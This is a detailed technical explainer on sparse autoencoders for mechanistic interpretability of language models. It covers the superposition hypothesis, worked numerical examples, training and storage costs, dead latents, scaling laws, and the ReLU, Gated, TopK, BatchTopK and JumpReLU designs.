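# Sparse autoencoders for interpreting neural network activations: methods and open resources

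## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why apply one to a neural network's activations?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It takes a list of numbers that the larger network computes partway through its work and rewrites the list as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic script or the apostrophe in a contraction. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs by breaking it into parts that people can study separately. Researchers began using it on language models in 2022 and 2023, and the literature has grown quickly since. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies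 in natural language processing alone.

### Activations, neurons and directions

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from it and adds the result back. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. The hidden units of the MLP are its neurons, and each neuron outputs one number per token. An activation is any such list of numbers, taken from one place in the network for one piece of input.

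Activations are hard to interpret one neuron at a time. Some neurons respond to one kind of thing, but more are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. There is even less reason to expect single coordinates of the residual stream to be meaningful, because no step in the architecture singles them out.

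A looser idea is that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many coordinates. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". If concepts are directions, an activation is a sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present.

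### The superposition hypothesis

A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs to represent far more properties of text than that. An earlier Anthropic paper, *Toy Models of Superposition* by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), developed the hypothesis that networks use superposition, meaning they store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only almost perpendicular. When one feature is present, others that point partly the same way seem slightly present too, which is called interference. There is little interference if most features are absent most of the time.

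To test whether a network would learn to do this, Elhage and colleagues generated artificial inputs with known features and trained a tiny network to compress them into fewer numbers and then restore them. In one experiment, the network had to fit 20 features into 5 dimensions. When every feature was always present, it kept the five most important and dropped the others. As the features became rarer, it stored more than five, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Two features can share a dimension this way, one on the positive side and one on the negative, provided they rarely occur together. This depends on a ReLU at the output, a function that sets negative numbers to zero and so removes much of the interference. A purely linear network never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions.

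These are toy networks, and the authors say it is very unclear how much carries over to real ones. Superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though the network contains no superposition. Partly for this reason, the group gave up on building language models whose neurons each respond to a single feature. In 2026, some researchers argued that superposition may not cause polysemanticity at all.

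### From dictionary learning to the autoencoder

If the hypothesis holds for some layer, its activations are sums of a few directions from a long unknown list. Finding that list is a case of a general problem called sparse dictionary learning. Tools such as principal component analysis (PCA) cannot solve it, because they return at most as many directions as the space has dimensions. The problem had come up earlier in neuroscience, when Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked in a 1997 paper on sparse coding whether the primary visual cortex represents images with an overcomplete set of elements (more elements than the input has dimensions), with few active at any time.

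The surplus of directions also makes the problem hard. An activation has infinitely many exact decompositions, and only the requirement that few entries be active narrows them down. Finding the sparsest one exactly is computationally intractable in general. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical algorithms but chose the autoencoder, a weaker method, partly because it can handle billions of samples. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might find features that the network itself cannot read, whereas an autoencoder is structured much like an MLP layer.

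The autoencoder has two halves. Write x for the activation, a vector of d numbers. The encoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

and the decoder computes

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training determines the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vectors b_enc and b_dec. The encoder subtracts a fixed offset from the activation, computes a weighted sum of the result for each dictionary entry, and sets negative values to zero. This gives z, which has one value per entry. The entries are called latents, and the number of latents is the width of the dictionary. Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one latent, the vector it contributes when active. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these contributions plus the offset.

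Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … ).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows in proportion to total latent activity, and the constant λ sets its weight relative to the first. Decoder directions must keep length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions to match. Many later designs replace the L1 penalty with other ways of limiting the number of active latents.

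### Three features in two dimensions

A case small enough for hand calculation shows what the penalty does. Take an activation space with two dimensions and three features, whose directions are arrows of length 1 set 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Elhage and colleagues find that this triangle is the best way to fit three equally important and equally rare features into a plane. If the first feature is present with strength 2 and the others are absent, then x = (2, 0). Reading the coordinates one at a time would mislead, because the second coordinate goes up when feature 2 is present and down when feature 3 is, so it doesn't represent either feature alone.

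The three arrows add up to zero, so adding an equal amount of all three to any decomposition doesn't change the total. For example, 2d₁, 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃ and 12d₁ + 10d₂ + 10d₃ all equal (2, 0). They have the same squared error, but their penalties differ because their coefficients sum to 2, 5 and 32. The true decomposition, 2d₁, has the smallest penalty and uses only one latent.

An encoder can find it in a single step. If the rows of W_enc are the same three arrows and the offsets are zero, the dot products of x with the arrows are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU then sets the negative values to zero, which gives (2, 0, 0).

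The same encoder is less accurate when features occur together, so the scheme relies on features being rare. If features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, they partly cancel, and the encoder returns 0.5 for each. If all three are present equally, the activation is (0, 0), the same as when none are present, so no method could recover them.

The L1 penalty selects the right latent here, but it also shrinks that latent's value, so the feature appears weaker than it is. With λ = 1, the best value for the one active latent is the z that minimises (2 − z)² + z, which is 1.5 rather than 2.

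### Latents and features

In the example, we knew the true directions in advance. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so it helps to distinguish a feature, which is a property of the input that the model is assumed to represent internally, from a latent, which is an entry in the autoencoder's dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) use separate symbols for the network's unknown directions and the learned ones, and they aim to find a learned direction close to each unknown one.

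The loss does not force each latent to match a feature of the model. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovering a specified structure is a separate outcome. A latent may match a feature, cover only part of one, blend two that tend to occur together, or correspond to nothing in the model. Researchers blur this distinction when they call latents "features" or "learned features". Bricken and colleagues do so too, though they take no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

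Under the superposition hypothesis, an activation represents more features than it has dimensions, so the dictionary has to be wider than the activation. The hypothesis doesn't specify how much wider, so researchers choose the width by trial and error. Dictionaries in the 2023 papers ranged from half to 256 times the size of the activation.

### The first results

Researchers can check an autoencoder against true features by generating the data themselves. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, did this in their December 2022 interim research report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They used random directions as the true features, twice as many as the space had dimensions, and mixed a few at a time to make the data. Some features appeared more often than others, and some tended to occur together. They trained an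 autoencoder on the mixtures alone, then looked for the latent closest in direction to each true feature.

The match was nearly complete for dictionaries between one and eight times the true number of features, and the acceptable values of λ spanned almost a factor of ten. When λ was too low, the autoencoder reconstructed the data well but missed the directions behind it, so a small reconstruction error does not prove that the latents are the right ones. How useful such tests are also depends on how closely the artificial data resemble real activations. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) judge commonly used synthetic experiments too small and unrealistic to be meaningful, and offer a larger benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features.

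The Conjecture results on a real network were inconclusive. The researchers applied the method to the MLP activations of a six-layer transformer they had trained on Wikipedia text. Dictionaries of different sizes should converge on the same directions if those directions are really there, but theirs often contained different ones. Sharkey later called this part of the work underwhelming and suspected undertraining. Sharkey also regretted publishing a tentative guess that the model, whose vectors had 256 dimensions, had more than 100,000 features, because many readers gave the guess too much weight.

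Two groups extended the method in 2023. The first, Cunningham and colleagues, supervised by Sharkey, worked mainly on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open language model with 512 numbers per token. Their main comparison used a dictionary of 1,024 latents, twice the size of the residual stream. They had GPT-4 write a description of each latent from text that activates it, then had GPT-3.5 use the description to predict the latent's activity on other text. They scored interpretability by the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

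In the early layers, the latents scored well above the model's own coordinates, random directions, and the directions that PCA and a related technique, independent component analysis (ICA), find. The advantage shrank with depth, and by layer 4 the latents did only about as well as ICA. In the final layer they showed minimal improvement. Individual scores varied a good deal. For example, the first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The method had mixed success on MLP activations, where many latents never activated.

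The group also tested whether latents affect what the model does. They gave the larger Pythia-410M sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They then ran the same sentence with a different name in place of Bob, copied the values of selected latents from that run into the original run, and measured how close the output came to the output for the changed sentence. Reaching the same effect took fewer edits with latents than with PCA components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which suggests that the advantage comes from sparsity.

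The autoencoder's latents left out a good deal of the information the model used. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstructions, perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

The second group, Bricken and colleagues, published in October 2023 and chose a much simpler network, a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied an autoencoder with 4,096 latents in detail. Of those latents, 168 never activated on 100 million examples, and 292 activated on fewer than one token in a million. They left both sets out of the analysis.

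A human rater who did not know which items were latents and which were neurons scored 162 of them on a scale with a maximum of 14. The score reflected how confident the rater was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the text that activated the item and the tokens that the item made more likely. The samples came from the whole range of activity, because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single concept if one inspects only their strongest responses. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 means that the rater could not form a hypothesis. All the scores came from one rater, who was also one of the paper's authors.

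Their most detailed case study concerns a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is highly active. The neuron whose activity best matches the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. This is stronger evidence than the match with the input, because the autoencoder was not trained on the model's outputs. A second transformer, which differed only in its random initialization, yielded a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with the first latent's. When the model's weights were randomly shuffled, the same procedure produced many latents for single tokens, and the others were hard to interpret. The richer latents therefore seem to depend on what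 the model learned, not just on patterns in the text.

It is harder to say how much of the layer the dictionary accounts for. Bricken and colleagues tested this by replacing the MLP activations with the reconstruction, and separately by deleting them altogether. Replacing them harmed the model's predictions 21% as much as deleting them, so by this measure the 4,096 latents recover 79% of what the MLP contributes to prediction. A dictionary of 131,072 latents with the same λ recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues advise caution with these figures because they expect a long tail of rare features, in which each further percentage point takes more latents than the last.

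Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the main experiment on a different one-layer model and reported in a comment alongside the paper that the core results seemed to hold. However, more than half of his latents were active on fewer than one token in ten thousand, and nearly all of these had the same encoder direction. This direction reappeared when he retrained from other random starting points, and he could not work out what it meant.

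## How is a sparse autoencoder trained, and what does it cost?

A sparse autoencoder is trained on activations from one place in one model, so a training run starts with choosing a model, a layer and a site within the layer. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes a large open set of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained for its Gemma 2 language models, using three sites per layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP. Training at every layer takes a lot of compute, and many groups pick just one. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024), OpenAI researchers chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 because they wanted one with many features that was not yet specialised for predicting the next token.

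### Collecting the activations

The researchers then run text through the model and record the activation at each token. Lieberum and colleagues used text similar to the pretraining data of an earlier Gemma model, and skipped the special tokens that mark the start or end of a text or pad it to a fixed length. At four bytes per number, 8 billion activations from a single site of Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes of disk space.

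The alternative is streaming, which means generating activations, training on them immediately and discarding them. This saves disk space, but the model has to process the text again for every new dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They stored theirs so that they could retrain dictionaries with different settings. Streaming suits a group that has little disk space or knows its settings in advance. Stored activations must also reach the processors quickly. Training one autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B requires more than a gibibyte of activations per second, so Lieberum and colleagues had several training jobs share the same disk reads.

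Neighbouring tokens come from the same document and tend to have related activations, so researchers shuffle the activations before training. The Gemma Scope group shuffled them in buckets of about a million. They guessed that a perfect shuffle would not help much, but did not check this systematically.

The group next normalised the activations, dividing all those from a site by one constant chosen so that their mean squared length was 1. Before normalisation, the typical length of an activation vector can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. The squared reconstruction error grows with the square of that length, but the number of active latents does not, so a sparsity weight λ that works at one layer may be far too weak or too strong at another. After normalisation, the same λ works in many places.

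### Activations of extreme size

Even at a single site, a few activations can be far larger than the rest, so a squared-error loss weights them very heavily. Gao and colleagues found that at most layers of GPT-2 small, the residual stream vector at the first token is more than ten times as long as those at other positions. Earlier work linked such massive activations to positions that attention heads attend to by default.

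Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance of the residual stream lay along a single direction in the middle layers of ten language models. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in the other directions unexplained. Reconstructing the dominant direction also uses up latents. Many different groups of latents can reconstruct it equally well, so dictionaries trained from different random starting points used different groups.

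A common remedy is to filter out the extreme activations. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen Team at Alibaba, does this and reports that in two of the team's models most extreme activations occurred at the first token. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a stricter filter that removes start-of-text tokens and any activation whose length is more than ten times a reference value. Dropping only the first position may not be enough. In Delisle and Tan's measurements, dropping it cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

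Their own solution is to remove the component along the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. The resulting autoencoders did up to 44% less damage to the model's predictions with the same number of active latents. The error in the other directions fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models they tested.

### Initialisation and training

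The decoder directions start as random vectors of length 1, and the encoder matrix starts as the transpose of the decoder matrix. Each latent therefore begins by detecting the same direction that it adds to the reconstruction, though the two directions can diverge during training. Gao and colleagues found that this initialization substantially lowers the reconstruction error.

At each step, the training program computes the loss on a batch of activations, adjusts the weights, and rescales every decoder direction to length 1. The L1 penalty makes this rescaling necessary, as the previous section explained. Gao and colleagues use a design called TopK, which keeps only the k largest latents on each token and needs no penalty. They found that rescaling still reduced its error slightly.

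If the loss includes a sparsity penalty, the penalty's weight usually starts at zero and rises over the first few thousand training steps, so the latents can learn useful directions before the penalty pushes their activations towards zero.

Users want to feed in raw activations, so the last step is to build the normalisation into the weights. If s is the constant by which the researchers divided the activations, the trained encoder computes z = ReLU(W_enc(x/s − b_dec) + b_enc). Multiplying both sides by s gives

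s z = ReLU(W_enc x + s(b_enc − W_enc b_dec)).

The released autoencoder can therefore use the same encoder and decoder matrices. Its encoder offset becomes s(b_enc − W_enc b_dec), its decoder offset becomes s b_dec, and its latents are on the scale of the raw activations. In JumpReLU designs, which set a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, the thresholds must also be multiplied by s.

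### Recipes for base and chat models

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to the Gemma 3 models, with a learning rate of 0.00007 and batches of 4,096 activations. The sparsity penalty rose over the first 50,000 steps, or about 205 million activations, compared with 10,000 steps in the first Gemma Scope. The penalty depends on how far the number of active latents is from a chosen target, which makes it easier to train a dictionary with a given L0. A second penalty targets latents that are active too often. An aggressive version eliminated all latents active on more than 10% of tokens.

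Chat models are base models trained further to follow instructions. To make their chat dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues started with the dictionaries for the corresponding base models and fine-tuned them on conversations. They took user prompts from two open datasets and generated the replies with the Gemma models. This works because a dictionary trained on a base model usually reconstructs the chat model's activations fairly well, though earlier experiments found exceptions, including a first-generation Gemma model whose weights had changed unusually much during chat training. According to McDougall and colleagues, starting from the base dictionaries speeds up training and lets researchers compare the base and chat dictionaries directly.

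He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders directly on the chat versions of three Qwen3 models. They used text from FineWeb-Edu, an open collection of educational web pages, which makes the work easier to reproduce than releases based on private data. The learning rate was 0.0002, with batches of 20,480 tokens and 5 to 9 billion tokens per model. Neither group reports comparing the two approaches on the same chat model, so it is unclear how much is lost by training on web pages instead of conversations.

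*Qwen-Scope* mostly covers base models and uses text from the company's own pretraining data. Its autoencoders keep the 50 or 100 largest latents on each token. Their loss includes an auxiliary term, with a weight of 1/32, to prevent dead latents.

### Dead latents

A dead latent never activates on the data. Researchers usually count a latent as dead if it has not activated for some number of tokens, often 10 million. An inactive latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the ordinary loss produces no gradient for its encoder weights, and it tends to stay dead. Wide dictionaries can have many dead latents. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when training without countermeasures. They also cite an Anthropic dictionary in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

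Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, review the remedies. Bricken and colleagues used resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new weights that point towards activations the autoencoder reconstructs badly. The auxiliary loss, which Gao and colleagues introduced, works continuously. It takes the current reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, and uses the most strongly responding dead latents (typically 512) to produce an estimate ê of that error. The total loss becomes

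L + α‖e − ê‖²,

where α is typically 1/32. Dead latents thus learn to supply what the live ones miss, at about 10% extra computing cost. Together with the transposed encoder start, this left only 7% of latents dead in the group's largest dictionary.

The auxiliary loss doesn't always prevent latents from dying. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that dead latents became more common in their synthetic benchmark when only about 15 latents were active per input. Many of these latents still activated, but too rarely to count as alive. The researchers take this as a sign that training had settled on a poor solution.

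The same settings give almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. Simon and colleagues traced the difference to activation outliers, which they define as coordinates that are large and nearly constant across all inputs. These differ from massive activations, which are spikes at particular tokens.

Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If a latent's initial encoder weight for that coordinate is 0.01, the coordinate always adds about 10 to the latent's input, and if the weight is −0.01, it subtracts about 10. The other coordinates rarely contribute enough to change the input's sign, so the initial weight determines whether the latent is almost always active or almost never active.

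More generally, if w is a latent's encoder weights and μ is the mean activation, then

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ).

The first term is constant and the second varies with the input. Simon and colleagues measure their relative size by γ, the length of the mean vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For a ReLU autoencoder tested on 100,000 inputs, they derive an expected share of latents dead at the start of Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This is about 1 in 100,000 for γ = 1, 20% for γ = 5 and 39% for γ = 15, and it approaches 50% as γ grows. TopK leaves more latents dead, because the k latents most aligned with the mean are selected on every input. With 8,192 latents and k = 64, the share approaches 99.2% as γ grows. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the measured share of dead latents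 was 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK.

Training can in principle fix this, because the encoder subtracts a learned offset, b_dec, which can come to equal the mean. But the offset changes slowly. In experiments on artificial data with γ of 30 or more, it had reached only 50% to 70% of the mean after 2 million steps, and 75% to 90% of latents were still dead. The auxiliary loss doesn't speed this up, because it also passes dead latents through a ReLU, which gives no training signal to those with negative inputs.

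The fix is to set b_dec to the mean activation, or a similar central value, before training. On AlphaFold3, this reduced the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. On ESM3, a protein model, a dictionary of 2,048 latents initialized this way captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while one of 8,192 latents without this initialization captured 73. The fix was not enough for Evo1, a genomic model in which 4 of 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance. Evo1 also required rescaling the activations so that all directions had equal variance.

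The finding matters less for language models, where Simon and colleagues trained autoencoders without dead latents on every model they tried. Both Gemma Scope releases start b_dec at zero.

### Scaling laws

In 2024, Gao and colleagues measured how the reconstruction error of TopK autoencoders depends on compute, width and sparsity. On GPT-4 activations, the error followed a power law in training compute, except for the smallest autoencoders. They had reservations about this comparison because autoencoders are trained to obtain latents, and a wider dictionary can reach a lower error without having better latents.

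They therefore also trained dictionaries until the error stopped improving. The number of tokens this took grew roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the dictionary's width. A dictionary ten times as wide needs about four times as many tokens, and each token takes about ten times as much compute, so the total compute rises roughly fortyfold.

For GPT-4, their fitted formula for the final error is approximately

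L(n, k) = 0.61 k^0.26 n^(−0.017 − 0.042 ln k) + 0.27 k^(−0.085).

L is the fraction of variance unexplained, and k is the number of active latents. Doubling the width reduces the first term by about 11% when k is 32 and by about 14% when k is 128. The second term does not depend on width and is about 0.20 at k = 32, so by this formula even an arbitrarily wide dictionary would leave about a fifth of the variance unexplained. Gao and colleagues had not expected this limit, because a large enough autoencoder can in principle reconstruct its input perfectly. They suspect that part of the activation has little structure to learn, somewhat like noise. The formula holds only when k is much smaller than the dimension of the activation. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error.

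Their largest run trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. They split the autoencoder into 512 parts and wrote code that skips multiplications by inactive latents, which in theory cuts computation by up to a factor of six. Even so, they didn't have enough compute to train until the error levelled off. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

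### Size, storage and compute

A full set of dictionaries can be larger than the model it describes. Qwen3-8B has activations of 4,096 numbers, and *Qwen-Scope* provides a dictionary of 65,536 latents for each of the model's 36 layers. The encoder and decoder matrices each contain 4,096 × 65,536 numbers, or about 268 million. That makes about 537 million parameters per layer and about 19 billion for all 36 layers, more than twice as many as the model has. The release offers each dictionary at two sparsity levels, which doubles the total.

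Training a single dictionary takes much less compute. Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 activations for a dictionary of 131,000 latents in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's AI processors. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day. But their main release contains more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity levels, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project stored about 20 pebibytes of activations and used more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

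For the second release, Google DeepMind (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much as for the first, and more than a trillion trained parameters. The release includes dictionaries that span several layers, and their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues reduced the resources needed by building these multi-layer dictionaries from ones they had already trained on single layers.

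Researchers with smaller budgets train on less data. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports a run on one layer of Qwen3-8B with 65,536 latents and 500 million tokens, a sixteenth of the tokens Gemma Scope used for most of its widths. Reusing a smaller model's dictionary can also save compute. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching* describes how to learn a simple map between the residual streams of a small and a large model and use it to convert the small model's dictionary. Training on the larger model can take 50% less compute when it starts from the converted dictionary.

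## How do the main designs decide which learned features are active?

The L1 penalty in the original autoencoder keeps most latents at zero, but it also shrinks the active ones. Most later designs are meant to limit the number of active latents without making their values too small.

### Shrinkage

Suppose a latent's decoder direction matches a feature exactly, and the feature is present with strength a. With an L1 penalty the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at

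z = a − λ/2.

The latent's value is therefore too low by λ/2, however strong the feature is. (If a is less than λ/2, the best value is zero.) Researchers call this shrinkage. A higher λ makes the autoencoder sparser but worsens the shrinkage.

A penalty on the number of active latents would avoid this. If each active latent adds λ to the loss regardless of its value, the loss is λ at z = a and a² at z = 0. The best choice is therefore z = a when a is greater than √λ, and z = 0 otherwise. In the first section's example, with a = 2 and λ = 1, this gives the correct value of 2 instead of 1.5. The penalty is called an L0 penalty because L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. It is hard to train with because a count changes in jumps, and gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly.

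In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, correcting the values of active latents after training closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK autoencoders. They kept the set of active latents fixed and searched for the values that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU autoencoders, the values tended to rise, as expected if they had shrunk, and the error fell. Cunningham and Conerly, in *Comparing TopK and Gated SAEs to standard SAEs*, attribute the gains of newer designs mainly to reduced shrinkage, but the experiment by Gao and colleagues suggests that these designs also learn better directions or pick better latents.

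### Four rules applied to the same two tokens

The encoder first computes one number per latent, W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc, called the pre-activation. The designs differ in which of these numbers they keep. In the table, an autoencoder with five latents processes two tokens.

| Rule | Token A | Token B | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | 3.0, 1.4, 1.2, 0.3, −0.5 | −0.4, 0.2, 0.6, −1.0, 0.9 | |
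| ReLU: keep positive values | 3.0, 1.4, 1.2, 0.3, 0 | 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0, 0.9 | 4 and 3 |
| TopK: keep the 2 largest per token | 3.0, 1.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.6, 0, 0.9 | 2 and 2 |
| BatchTopK: keep the 4 largest across both tokens | 3.0, 1.4, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.9 | 3 and 1 |
| JumpReLU: keep values above 1 | 3.0, 1.4, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3 and 0 |

A ReLU encoder could activate the same latents as JumpReLU if training lowered every encoder offset by 1. Token A would then get 2.0, 0.4 and 0.2, so the third latent would fall from 1.2 to 0.2. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) uses a similar example to argue for a threshold. When a feature is absent, its pre-activation is low but can still be positive. A ReLU encoder must therefore either let these false positives through or understate the feature when it is present.

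### Gated autoencoders

An encoder has two jobs: to detect which features are present and to estimate how strong they are. Only detection needs a sparsity penalty. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore split the encoder into a gate g and a magnitude m:

g = W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate

m = W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag

zᵢ = ReLU(mᵢ) if gᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise.

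The gate is an on-off switch, so the reconstruction error gives it no gradient. The loss has two extra terms to train it:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(ReLU(g₁) + ReLU(g₂) + …) + ‖x − x̂_g‖².

The second term is an L1 penalty on the gate alone. In the third, x̂_g is a reconstruction from the positive gate values, which forces the gate to detect features useful for reconstruction. This reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the third term does not affect the decoder directions. The gate values still shrink, but the autoencoder's output uses the magnitudes, which are not penalized.

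Training a Gated autoencoder runs the decoder twice, which raises the compute for each step by about 50%. To limit parameters, each latent uses the same encoder direction for its gate and its magnitude, with a separate scale and offset. This makes the gate equivalent to a threshold on the magnitude, so a trained Gated autoencoder activates latents by the same rule as a JumpReLU autoencoder, although the two designs learn the threshold differently.

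In tests on language models with up to 7 billion parameters, Gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents as ReLU autoencoders for comparable reconstruction. The ReLU autoencoders had 50% more latents in total, to equalise training compute.

### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK has no sparsity penalty and thus no shrinkage. The encoder is

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec)),

and the loss is the squared error plus the auxiliary term for dead latents. Researchers can also choose L0 directly instead of trying several values of λ.

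TopK autoencoders use exactly k latents for every token. Gao and colleagues consider this likely suboptimal and would prefer to fix only the average number. Their autoencoders also overfit to k. As they allowed more latents after training, the reconstruction error fell slightly and then rose sharply. Training on k and 4k latents at once, with the second loss weighted by 1/8, prevented this but made the reconstruction at k slightly worse.

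A poor choice of k can also stop the autoencoder from finding the right directions. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit on active latents to a whole batch. For n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest values, whichever tokens they belong to. In one of their autoencoders, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. The start-of-text token, whose activation carries little information, had very few.

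With this rule, a token's latents depend on which other tokens are in the batch. After training, the same text should always give the same latents, so the researchers record the smallest surviving value in each of many batches and use the average as a fixed threshold θ. In the table, the smallest surviving value is 0.9. If a second batch gave 1.1, θ would be 1.0, and token B would lose its only latent. A trained BatchTopK autoencoder thus works like a JumpReLU autoencoder in which all latents share one threshold.

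### JumpReLU

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θᵢ. If πᵢ is the pre-activation, then

zᵢ = πᵢ H(πᵢ − θᵢ),

where H is the step function, equal to 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The loss uses an L0 penalty:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents).

For any single token, a slight change in θᵢ almost never changes the loss, because no pre-activation crosses the threshold. The gradient with respect to θᵢ is therefore zero. But over many tokens some pre-activations do lie close to the threshold, so the average loss changes smoothly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive its gradient:

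dE[L]/dθᵢ = (E[Iᵢ | πᵢ = θᵢ] − λ) pᵢ(θᵢ), where Iᵢ = 2θᵢ dᵢ·(x − x̂).

Here dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction, and pᵢ(θᵢ) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold. Iᵢ measures how much the squared error rises when the latent drops out, and λ is how much the penalty falls. If dropping borderline cases lowers the penalty more than it raises the error, training raises the threshold. For the isolated latent in the shrinkage example, dropping a value of θ raises the squared error by θ², so the threshold settles at √λ. The threshold of 1 in the table corresponds to λ = 1.

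To estimate this gradient, the training program replaces the derivative of the step function, which is zero almost everywhere, with 1/ε inside a window of width ε around the threshold and zero outside it. This kind of substitute is called a straight-through estimator. The estimate is noisy if ε is too small, because few tokens have pre-activations inside the window, and biased if ε is too large. The L0 penalty affects only the thresholds, while the encoder and decoder matrices learn from the reconstruction error alone.

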